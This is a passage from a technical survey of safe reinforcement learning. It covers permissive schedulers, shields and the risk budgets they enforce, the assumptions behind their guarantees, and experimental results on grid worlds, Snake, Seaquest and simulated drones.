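If the scheduler allowed all four actions in the example, the last condition would force *p*(*s*₁) to be at least 0.6 and *p*(*s*₀) to be at least 0.36, which violates the first condition. The solver therefore has to block *a* or *c*.

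Each round of the method then has four steps:

1. The solver finds a safe permissive scheduler that does not contain any of the policies learned in earlier rounds.
2. A Q-learner explores inside it, records the costs it meets and finds the cheapest policy there.
3. A program computes the cheapest policy in the whole model, ignoring safety and using the lower bound for every cost not yet known. No safe policy can cost less than this.
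4. The method stops if the best safe policy so far is cheap enough for the designer or matches the lower bound from step 3.

In the worst case, the method goes through all safe deterministic policies, so it eventually finds the one with the lowest cost. It can miss randomized policies with a lower cost, such as the coin toss above. Junges and colleagues describe an extension to randomized policies that choose among a fixed number of distributions in each state.

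Exploration inside the scheduler is safe in the sense that each episode from the initial state ends in a bad state with probability at most λ. This bound still holds if the learner changes its policy during an episode, because memory cannot raise the maximum probability of reaching a bad state in a Markov decision process. But the bound applies to each episode separately, so with λ = 0.1, a learner may fail about 100 times in 1,000 episodes.

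Junges and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. In the first, a robot crosses a grid while avoiding a janitor who moves at random, and its fuel use depends on the surface. In the second, a machine such as a sawmill has to follow a line and is more likely to stray from it at higher speeds. In the third, an explorer has to cross a grid without going too far between successful messages to its controller. The computing times cover only the search for schedulers. The paper gives no unit for them, but they are presumably in seconds.

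| Task | States | λ | Cheapest safe cost | Rounds | Total time | Lower and upper bound on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 1 | 813 | 84 to 88.6 |
| | | | | 2 | 2,578 | 84 to 88.6 |
| Line, smaller | 455 | 0.01 | 716.0 | 1 | 41 | 715.4 to 717.1 |
| | | | | 13 | 306 | 715.9 to 716.5 |
| Line, larger | 625 | 0.12 | 966.0 | 1 | 304 | 964.8 to 968.2 |
| | | | | 8 | 738 | 965.6 to 966.7 |
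| Explorer, smaller | 823 | 0.08 | 54.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.3 to 113.3 |
| | | | | 3 | 105 | 0.3 to 57.3 |
| Explorer, larger | 1,495 | 0.12 | 72.9 | 1 | 15 | 0.42 to 163.1 |
| | | | | 7 | 1,319 | 0.42 to 78.2 |

In the janitor task, the learner found the best policy in the first round, but the method had not proved it was the best after the second, because the lower bound was still 84. The explorer's lower bound is almost useless because its computation ignores safety, and an explorer that never sends messages is unsafe but spends very little energy.

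### Multi-strategies with penalties

The solver's conditions do not determine how much freedom the scheduler should leave. Junges and colleagues add allowed actions one at a time until no more can be added. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) instead minimizes penalties for blocked actions, as others had done for games without chance. Its models have a controller, an opponent and random outcomes. In the paper, a *multi-strategy* is a memoryless non-deterministic strategy, and it must keep an expected total, such as travel time, within a limit. A bound on the probability of reaching a state is a special case of such a limit.

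In one example, a robot has to get from one corner of a small map to another in at most 5 moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5. A multi-strategy can allow both routes and block only one move north. If every blocked action has weight 1, this multi-strategy has a penalty of 1.

There are two ways to add up penalties. *Static* penalties count every blocked action in the model once. *Dynamic* penalties build up during play, as in the work of Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues, but the total is the highest expected one.

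A multi-strategy can also choose at random which set of actions to allow. Suppose the controller must choose between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and its average reward must be at least 0.5. Blocking the second action has a penalty of 1, and blocking the first has no penalty. A deterministic multi-strategy has to block the second action, for a penalty of 1. A randomized one can allow only the first action half the time and only the second the other half, which halves the average penalty and still gives an average reward of 0.5.

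With randomization and static penalties, however, there may be no best multi-strategy. Suppose an agent has to leave a room eventually, and blocking "stay" has weight 1. If the multi-strategy blocks "stay" with probability ε > 0 at each step, the agent eventually leaves with probability 1, and the penalty is ε. The designer can make the penalty as close to 0 as they like, but at exactly 0 the agent could stay forever.

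Dräger and colleagues use a reduction from the knapsack problem to prove that deciding whether a multi-strategy can stay within a given penalty is NP-hard in all these variants. The problem is in NP for deterministic multi-strategies and in PSPACE for randomized ones. By contrast, Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues could find the best strategy in polynomial time for games without chance in which the player must reach a goal.

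To compute a deterministic multi-strategy, Dräger and colleagues use mixed integer linear programming, which minimizes a linear expression under linear conditions when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Here *y*(*s*, *a*) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows *a* in *s* and 0 otherwise, and *x*(*s*) is the expected reward that the controller is sure to get from *s*. The main condition is

*x*(*s*) ≤ *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *x*(*s′*) + 1 − *y*(*s*, *a*).

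All expected totals are first scaled to lie below 1, so the condition has no effect when *y*(*s*, *a*) is 0. In a loop without reward, the condition becomes *x*(*s*) ≤ *x*(*s*), which is true for any value, so the solver could count reward that is never received. Additional variables prevent this by requiring progress toward an actual reward.

The solver finds better multi-strategies as it runs, and each one satisfies the specification, so a designer can stop it early. For randomized multi-strategies, the conditions would contain products of two unknowns, so Dräger and colleagues restrict the probabilities to multiples of 1/*M* for a chosen *M*. They prove that randomizing between two sets of actions per state is enough.

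Junges and colleagues found that high permissiveness scores can be misleading. If a scheduler blocks one action at the start and thereby makes a region with fifty actions unreachable, the solver can allow all fifty without risk. A static penalty then counts only one blocked action, although the learner may be confined to a small part of the model. They suggest counting only reachable states, but conditions that steered the solver toward reachability made it drastically slower. Dynamic penalties ignore unreachable states, but they can still favour early blocking, as they can in games without chance.

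### What a shield cannot know

The rest of the work here concerns *shields*, which check the actions a policy proposes and replace them if necessary. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, let the shield remember every state, action and choice so far, where a choice is a probability distribution over actions. They ask for two properties:

- The shield is *safe* if every policy fails with probability at most λ after the shield has corrected it.
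- The shield is *permissive* if it leaves every choice of every safe policy unchanged.

When λ = 0, a shield with both properties exists. For every λ strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state model in which no shield has both.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and the agent first moves to *s*₁ or *s*₂ with equal probability. In either state, it has a safe action and a risky action that leads straight to the bad state. A policy that takes the risky action in only one of the two states fails with probability 0.5, so it is safe. There are two such policies, one for each state, and a permissive shield must allow both, so it must allow both risky actions. But then it also allows a policy that takes the risky action in both states, which is certain to fail.

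Memory cannot solve this problem. In the example of Junges and colleagues, the two conflicting actions occur one after the other, so a strategy with memory can base its decision about the second on the first. Here the two actions lie on different branches, and each play follows only one branch. When the agent proposes the risky action in *s*₁, the shield would need information about what the agent would have done in *s*₂.

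A shield therefore has to assume something about the other branches. The *optimistic* shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions there. For each choice so far, it calculates how much that choice raised the lowest achievable probability of failure and multiplies this increase by the probability of reaching that point. It allows a choice as long as the sum of these products is at most λ minus the lowest achievable probability of failure at the start. This shield is permissive but not safe. In the example, each risky action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit, so the shield allows both.

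The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent takes the most dangerous actions on all other branches, so it is safe but blocks too much. If λ is 0.6 in the example, it assumes that the other branch uses up 0.5, which leaves 0.1 for the current one. The agent may then take the risky action with probability at most 0.2 in each state, so its overall probability of failure is at most 0.2, one third of the limit.

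A safe shield is *saturated* if no other safe shield allows all the same policies and at least one more. With λ = 0.5, the example has a saturated shield for every number *q* from 0 to 1, which allows the risky action with probability up to *q* in *s*₁ and up to 1 − *q* in *s*₂. (The paper's formula names the safe action in *s*₂ by mistake.) The total probability of failure is at most 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5. No two of these shields are comparable, because a larger *q* gives more freedom in *s*₁ and less in *s*₂. Heck and colleagues prove that every Markov decision process with a safe policy has a saturated shield. For models with loops, the proof needs the axiom of choice and gives no algorithm.

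In practice, the method builds a shield from recorded behaviour. It starts with the shield for λ = 0 and goes through the recorded choices one by one, adding a choice only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow is still safe. The resulting shield depends on the order of the records. If the first record takes the risk in *s*₁, the method reserves the whole limit for *s*₁ and later rejects the same risk in *s*₂.

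The shield can also be changed to allow more actions while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it could change during an episode, it would allow the risky action in *s*₁ when the episode led there, and the risky action in *s*₂ when the episode led there instead. The agent would then be certain to fail, although each change looks safe on its own.

Heck and colleagues compared their shields with two older kinds. The classical shield allows only the safest actions. The δ-shield blocks actions that are too much riskier than the safest one in the same state, but does not track the total risk. The following results are for agents that pursue reward without regard to safety, with λ = 20%. Each cell gives the probability of failure, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allows.

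| Model and number of states | Failure without a shield | Classical | δ-shield | Built online | Built from records | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 15 | 12.5% | 0%, 2.0% | 12.5%, 73.5% | 12.5%, 93.6% | 12.5%, 96.8% | 12.5%, 73.5% |
| Power management, 797 | 47.9% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87.0% | 9.7%, 90.8% | 15.5%, 92.4% |
| Drone, 1,859 | 24.0% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 53.8% | 20.0%, 65.6% | 5.4%, 23.9% |
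| Drone, about 87,000 | 91.2% | 0%, 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 19.7%, 73.3% | 20.0%, 74.3% | 0%, 16.0% |

The δ-shield exceeded the limit in two of the four models. In the largest model, it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the new shields, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. In the corridor, the unshielded agent was already safe, but even the shield built from the agent's own records blocked about 3% of its actions.

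Recorded histories are less useful if the agent rarely repeats itself. In the smaller drone model, when the agent acted at random, the shield built from records allowed 72.2% of actions, no more than the classical shield, while a memoryless shield allowed 81.2%. The study did not measure the reward that a learner would earn under each shield.

### Letting the agent allocate the risk

According to its summary, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a shield that admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This is possible despite the impossibility result because the agent has to specify in advance where it will take risks.

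The shield's memory contains a *violation budget*, which starts at λ. At each step, the agent picks an action and also a budget for every state that could come next. The shield imposes two conditions:

- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may receive a budget below the lowest probability of failure achievable from there.

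If the agent randomizes its choice, the first condition applies to the average over its options.

In the example with two branches, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. Before chance picks a branch, the agent can assign 1 to *s*₁ and 0 to *s*₂, the reverse, or any other split that averages 0.5. If it assigns 1 to *s*₁, it may take the risky action there but not in *s*₂. Each split corresponds to one of the saturated shields. In Heck and colleagues' construction, the order of the records determines the split, whereas here a learner can choose the split that brings the most reward.

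The same shield handles the example with four policies. With a budget of 0.3, an agent that takes *a* can assign at most 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 to *s*₁. This is enough to take *c* half of the time and *d* otherwise, but not to always take *c*. After *b*, the agent can assign 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which is enough to always take *c*. An agent that chooses *a* or *b* with equal probability and always takes *c* can assign 0.6 to *s*₁ after either action, which uses exactly 0.3 on average.

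The two papers also define admitting a policy differently. Heck and colleagues require the shield to pass every choice of a safe policy unchanged, without further information. The optimality theorem in *Robust Shielding* states that for every safe policy, some policy that obeys the shield earns at least as much reward, up to an error ε. This error is 0 if the designer has computed the lowest achievable probabilities of failure exactly. The safe policy cannot run unchanged, because the agent also has to supply suitable budgets.

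This is similar to building a strategy's memory into the vertices of a restricted game, except that a budget can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many states. The learner also has to learn how to divide its budget. In the experiments, a neural network learned the policy, with a heuristic for choosing the budgets.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026, *SC²*) extend shielding to specifications that nest one probability requirement inside another. Their algorithm is safe throughout training and optimal among all safe policies.

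### When the probabilities are learned

All these calculations need the transition probabilities, which a designer often has to estimate from data. If the estimated risk of an action is 1% but the true risk is 5%, a shield based on the estimate may allow actions it should block. *Robust Shielding* therefore computes an interval for each probability and assumes the worst values within those intervals.

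The intervals come from repeated trials of every action in every state, and each contains the true probability with confidence 1 − τ. If the model has *m* possible transitions, the intervals are all correct with confidence at least 1 − *m*τ. At that confidence, every policy that obeys the shield fails with probability at most λ in the real environment. If the confidence is 95%, there is up to a 5% chance that the data were misleading and the limit does not hold.

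Data alone cannot prove that a dangerous transition is impossible. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions and the overall confidence is 95%. If 1,000 trials of an action never lead to a particular state, the confidence interval for that transition's probability still extends to just over 1%. The designer must therefore know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability that any possible transition can have.

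The researchers tested the method on two versions of each of three tasks: media streaming, a grid world and a Pac-Man game. They used between 10 and 20,000 trials of each action in each state. With few trials, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. When a shield existed, it met the limit but reduced the reward at first. With more trials, the reward approached that of a shield that used the true probabilities. A shield based on single estimates instead of intervals often gave a higher reward, but it frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

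Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. An agent that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a failure, so the measurements are a weak check on the theorem. The trials also have to run before the shield exists, so they are harmless only in a simulator.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* deals with learning without a simulator. Its algorithm is given the possible transitions and estimates their probabilities while the agent learns. It recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes by default. The shield normally allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest.

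This procedure does not guarantee a limit on failures. The shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken, so small risks can add up. In 5% of steps, the agent also picks at random from all available actions, including blocked ones. The researchers found that without this exception, an overly restrictive early shield could stop the agent from gathering the data that would show other actions are safe.

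With the default settings, the final policies failed in 8.3% of episodes in an aircraft task, between 3.6% and 4.5% in three other tasks, and never in a fifth. In the fifth task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk at each of its 100 steps. The agent always took the safe road when the shield's lookahead was 100 steps or more, but with a lookahead of at most 75 steps, it took the risky road and failed in 40.1% of episodes.

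*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits the total risk over an episode by giving each step its own threshold, and the thresholds add up to at most λ. If λ is 5% and an episode has 100 steps, each step can have a threshold of 0.05%. The shield allows the agent's action only if a separate backup policy, trained to be as safe as possible, could take over afterwards with a risk below that step's threshold. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

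The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designer knows. If the true transition probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the first episode. If they are estimated, the guarantee is statistical and relies on looking a finite number of steps ahead. If the agent learns the risks directly, without a model, the shield becomes reliable only as the risk estimates converge, so it cannot guarantee safety early in training.

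## Shields in practice and the assumptions behind the guarantee

In the method of Wen and colleagues, the learner plays inside the restricted game, so the game graph has to contain everything that affects the reward. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) removed this requirement in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by computing the allowed actions from a small game that contains only what matters for safety. The learner can use a much richer state, such as the pixels of a video game, while the shield tracks the position in the small game and restricts the learner to the actions allowed there.

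### A safety game as an action filter

The designer provides a safety specification and an *abstraction*, a finite model of which observations can follow which actions. A program combines them into a safety game. In each round, the environment picks an observation ℓ and then the system picks an action *a*. The removal algorithm finds the winning region *W*. At position *g*, after observation ℓ, the shield allows the actions

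{ *a* : δ(*g*, ℓ, *a*) ∈ *W* },

where δ gives the next position. This is the rule "allow every move that ends in *W*", so the shield is the maximally permissive strategy of the safety game. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that it blocks no more than necessary. For every blocked action, they construct a Markov decision process that fits the abstraction and the play so far, in which allowing the action could lead to a violation whatever the learner does afterwards.

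One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, which the model defines as rising above 99 litres or falling below 1 litre. After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds. The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, and from closing it when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3. The learner has to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The game has only 602 states because it leaves out the heater.

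### Filtering before or after the choice

A *pre-shield* gives the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the learner choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. Versions of PPO and deep Q-learning, two common algorithms based on neural networks, accept one, as Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025.

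Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that is already trained. This helps when a robot behaves differently in reality than in the simulator where it trained. But as *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, the safe action that a post-shield substitutes may be far from the best one.

With a post-shield, the designer also has to decide how to reward a corrected action. Suppose the learner proposes *a*, the shield executes *b* instead, and the environment returns reward *r*. The learner can use *r* to update its estimate for *b*. For *a*, Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options:

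- The learner gives *a* a penalty. It can then learn to avoid *a* without ever having taken it, but its final policy may still propose unsafe actions.
- The learner gives *a* the reward *r* as well. It then has no reason to avoid *a*, because proposing *a* has the same effect as proposing *b*.

The shield has to stay on after training in both cases. The learner can also rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. This gives the learner more influence over the replacement and lets it update several estimates at once.

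The usual convergence proofs still hold with a shield if the learner's state includes the shield's current state and the shield picks replacement actions by a fixed rule, because the shield and the environment together then behave like an ordinary Markov decision process.

### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a desktop computer with the following results:

| Task | Safety rules | Time to compute the shield | Learning with a shield |
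|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | Faster |
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 seconds | Best with a ranking of three actions and no penalties |
| Simulated car | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | Faster |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | Not reported | No change in reward |
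| Water tank | No overflow, no dry tank, no rapid switching | Under 1 second | Same final reward, reached sooner |

The shielded learners followed the rules, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. On the smaller grid, a learner trained with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield never reached the highest reward.

These shields needed little computation because their games were coarse. The car drove around a block in an area of 480 × 480 pixels, but its shield received information only about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall.

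### The method in 2025 and 2026

By the time of the review, shields had moved beyond computer games into early work on robotics and autonomous driving. Koenighofer and colleagues demonstrate the method with a simulated delivery drone that has to avoid buildings and a second drone, which they assume is trying to collide with it. An unshielded learner eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions. The shielded learner had no collisions and needed a fraction of the training time.

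Pranger and Könighofer argue that reinforcement learning researchers rarely use shields because shields are hard to set up. Their earlier program, Tempest, ran from the command line, and users had to write models in a special language and connect the results to their learning software by hand. Their new library, Tempestpy, runs from a Python script that generates a model, calculates the risk of every action in every state, and passes the list of allowed actions to the learner. Model generation is automatic only for the grid worlds in an accompanying collection, MiniGridSafe. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), uses another open-source library, MASA-Safe-RL.

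Pranger and Könighofer tested their library on the slippery floor and the patrol world, where penalties alone had failed. On the floor, the agent slipped sideways with probability 0.1. One shield blocked actions with a risk above 1%, and another blocked those with a risk above 0.1%. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. In the patrol world, they used a shield that allowed no risk. Each result is an average over five runs.

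### Moves missing from the model

A shield protects only against moves that its model contains. If the inflow to the water tank can rise to 3 litres per second but the model does not include this, the shield would still allow the valve to be opened at 93 litres, which may add 9 litres and make the tank overflow.

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues offers no protection once the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. The game then counts as a win for the system. This rule is reasonable when solving the game, because otherwise the environment could win by making impossible moves. But it also means that the system can no longer lose, so the shield allows every action from that point on.

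Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield for avoiding bad states remains correct, though more cautious, if the model contains transitions that never happen in reality. (One sentence in the paper reverses this condition, but the formal definition is right.) If the agent must also reach a goal, the model needs exactly the right set of transitions, because the only route to the goal in the model might use a transition that never happens.

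A model can also become wrong over time. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, study a simulated vehicle that steers around ten round obstacles. The shield keeps the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance

*mv*² / (2*F*),

where *m* is the mass, *v* the speed towards the obstacle and *F* the maximum braking force. With *m* = 1, *F* = 2 and *v* = 1, this is 0.25. If wear reduces *F* to 0.5, the vehicle needs a distance of 1 to stop, but the old shield still lets it come four times closer.

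The researchers trained five shielded policies with *m* = 1 and *F* = 2, then changed the vehicle and ran each policy for 100 episodes per setting. With the old shield, collisions occurred mainly when the braking force was low or the mass was high. After an automatic update of the shield's parameters, the same policies had no collisions. With weak brakes, the updated shield intervened more often. Further training improved the reward when the vehicle could accelerate harder, but made little difference in other settings.

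The update works because the new mass and braking force are recorded in a model that the program can read. In the experiment, the simulator supplied these values. On a real vehicle, someone would first have to measure the worn brakes. A designer can instead assume weak brakes from the start, but the vehicle then has to drive more cautiously even when the brakes are new. Goodall and colleagues list as an open question whether any guarantee is possible when the environment's behaviour is truly unknown.

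### Assumptions that the environment breaks

Some specifications include explicit assumptions about the environment, as in the two-robot task with four corners. GR(1), short for *generalized reactivity of rank 1*, is a widely used class of such specifications. If the environment breaks an assumption, any behavior by the system satisfies the specification.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes how to repair the specification while the system is running. In one example, a pump must run after the water in a mine gets high, but must stay off after methane appears, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield has no action to allow.

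The repair has four steps:

1. A monitor notices the broken assumption, and the agent pauses.
2. A program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. If the system can no longer guarantee its rules, the program weakens the rules as well.
4. Another program computes a new shield.

In the mine, the pump now has to run only if the water is high and there is no methane. After 200,000 training steps under the original assumption, the researchers tested the agents in a mine that broke it:

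| Controller | Average reward | Episodes that obeyed the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller for the original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learner with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learner with the repairing shield | −765 | 100% |

The repairing shield complied fully and earned a much better reward than the compliant fixed controller. But the test used the repaired rules, which someone has to accept first. Logic alone can't decide whether the pump should stay off because of the methane or run because of the water. Georgescu and colleagues assume that pumping in methane is the greater danger. The system can always satisfy the new specification, but only because the program keeps weakening the old one until that is possible.

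Their title also describes the method as preserving liveness. They prove that the shield keeps the system in the winning region, so it can still reach its goals, but they state that the shield does not force it to. As in the game with *y* and *z*, a system can stay in the winning region forever and still lose.

The experiments don't test liveness either. In Seaquest, the submarine must never run out of oxygen and must keep rescuing divers at four depths, but an episode counted as a success if the submarine didn't run out of oxygen, whether or not it rescued divers. The researchers made oxygen run out twice as fast once it fell to 48 of 64 units. The original shield then failed in every episode, while the repairing shield never failed. Two methods that learn to limit violations without a shield also succeeded in every episode, but were so cautious that they earned very little reward. The published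 record of the repair shows that the program deleted the goals of rescuing divers at the two greatest depths.

The mine also has a liveness goal that high water must always recede eventually. This goal can only be met if periods of at least two steps without methane keep occurring. If they do, the pumping rule is enough to meet the goal, because it makes the pump run for two steps in each such period if the water stays high, which clears the water. But the assumption about methane is itself a liveness condition, so a monitor can only issue a warning after a long wait.

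### Rules missing from the specification

A shield enforces only what its specification covers, and the reward may favour behaviour that the specification should have ruled out. In Georgescu and colleagues' pump experiment, two of the shields used for comparison each enforced only one of the two rules. In every test episode, the learners with these shields obeyed the enforced rule and broke the other. The learner that was free to pump in methane received a higher reward (−669) than the learner that had to obey both rules (−765).

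The missing rule can also concern someone else's safety. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The shield prevented an agent's snake from running into itself or the other snake, but it did not prevent the other snake from running into the agent's. An agent could win by eating all its apples first or by making its opponent crash. In one experiment with rewards that encouraged risky play, the shielded agents concentrated on making the opponent crash. This is legitimate in Snake, but a delivery drone shielded in the same way could force other drones into collisions.

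The best remedy is to add the missing rule, but no algorithm can check that the list of rules is complete. Each new rule can also make the game larger or leave the system without a winning strategy.

### Errors in the observed state

The shield also relies on the real situation being matched to the right position in the small game. In Tempestpy, the user normally writes a *translation function* that turns the learner's observations into states of the model. If this function puts an obstacle in the wrong cell, the shield enforces its rules correctly but for the wrong situation. In Koenighofer and colleagues' example of a vision system, a shield can ensure that the agent never enters a state labelled "collision", but not that the camera recognises every object.

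Many experiments avoid this problem. In the original Seaquest experiment, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. MiniGridSafe generates the model from the same description as the environment, so the two match and need no translation function. A robot with a camera cannot use either solution.

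As in the example with two junctions, a shield can cope with incomplete observations by tracking every state the agent might be in. Carr and colleagues compute such shields without probabilities, because whether the agent can win with certainty depends only on which states are possible. They tested the shields on six grid tasks, including one where a robot has noisy information about its position and battery. Each shield took at most a few minutes to compute, and the shielded agents never broke a rule.

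The model still has to include every possible wrong reading. If a camera could fail to detect a person anywhere, the possible states would always include one with a person directly ahead. The robot might then have no safe action except standing still.

### How large the game can be

The removal algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the game, but the game grows exponentially with the number of moving objects. On a grid with 100 cells, the positions of one robot and one opponent give 100² = 10,000 combinations. With four opponents, there are 100⁵, or ten billion.

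Könighofer and colleagues state that current shields can handle environments with billions of states, although real applications may need far more. They report that Jansen and colleagues, in work on probabilistic shields, computed the risk from one opponent at a time and combined the results while the agent was running. In the example with four opponents, this would reduce ten billion combinations to 40,000. But a robot that can escape from each opponent separately may still be unable to escape from two at once, so this shortcut does not give the same guarantee as solving the full game. Tempestpy stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces.

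Könighofer and colleagues compute the shield while the program runs, rather than all in advance. In their Snake game, a snake can turn only at crossings, so the program uses the time between crossings to examine what could happen after the next one. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead averaged less than a second but took about three in the worst case. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps. They compare this with an offline shield that looked only 10 steps ahead on a map of similar size and took about six hours to compute.

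Such *online* shields need an agent that can wait for the calculation to finish. They also can't detect dangers beyond the last step they examine, so the agent may end up in a position where every action is risky.

### What happens when the shield is removed

An agent that never experiences a collision may not learn to avoid one. Könighofer and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents for Snake in four ways, then had each play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. In two of the four, the agent received a reward of −100 for every action the shield blocked during training.

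| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
| The same shield, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield that blocks only risks above 50%, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All three agents that had trained with a shield did worse in test games without one than the agent that had trained unshielded. Penalties for blocked actions narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers suspect this is because a blocked action may lead to a collision only several steps later, so the agent doesn't learn which mistake causes the crash.

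The four agents did almost equally well when the test games used a shield, including the one that had trained without it. A designer who can train in a simulator, where collisions do no harm, may therefore lose little by adding the shield only after training.

Carr and colleagues found that agents can partly learn to do without a shield if they continue training after its removal. They switched it off after 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, either at once or gradually, by applying it with a decreasing probability. The following numbers of violations are averages over the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode:

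| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

These results look better than those for Snake partly because the agents could learn from their mistakes after the shield was gone. The tasks also gave the unshielded agents few rewards to learn from, so the shield helped them find good behaviour. Even the gradual method left some violations, so it suits rules that an agent may occasionally break, such as avoiding minor damage, but not rules that must always hold.

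### Whether shields speed up learning

A shield can speed up learning by keeping the agent out of situations where it has nothing useful to learn. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to cross a maze of traps. Without a shield, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it received the reward for reaching the exit from the start of training. In Snake, shielded agents earned more reward during training than unshielded ones in every experiment. After training in one of these experiments, a simple learner won 96 of 100 games with its shield still in place, compared with 54 for a learner trained without one.

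The effect is small when the shield rarely blocks anything or when the goal is hard to find. In another of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to escape from a faster robot. Random actions led to the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The shield barely improved the final policy because most of the actions it blocked had only a tiny chance of causing a collision.

A strict shield can also block the most rewarding route. Koenighofer and colleagues let a drone fly past buildings in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. Shields that allowed a risk of up to 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps led to faster learning and more reward than no shield. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly all the way around a building, and it received less reward.

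However, a less permissive shield can lead to a higher reward. Georgescu and colleagues compared two shields for Seaquest before any change to the oxygen supply. One allowed every action that stayed in the winning region, and the other was stricter because it considered only the oxygen level and not the depth. After ten million training steps, the agents earned 224 with the permissive shield, 377 with the strict one, and 142 without a shield. The best possible reward under the permissive shield is at least as high as under the strict one, so the agents with the permissive shield evidently had not found the best policy by the end of training. Having fewer actions to choose from may have made a good policy easier to find under the strict shield.
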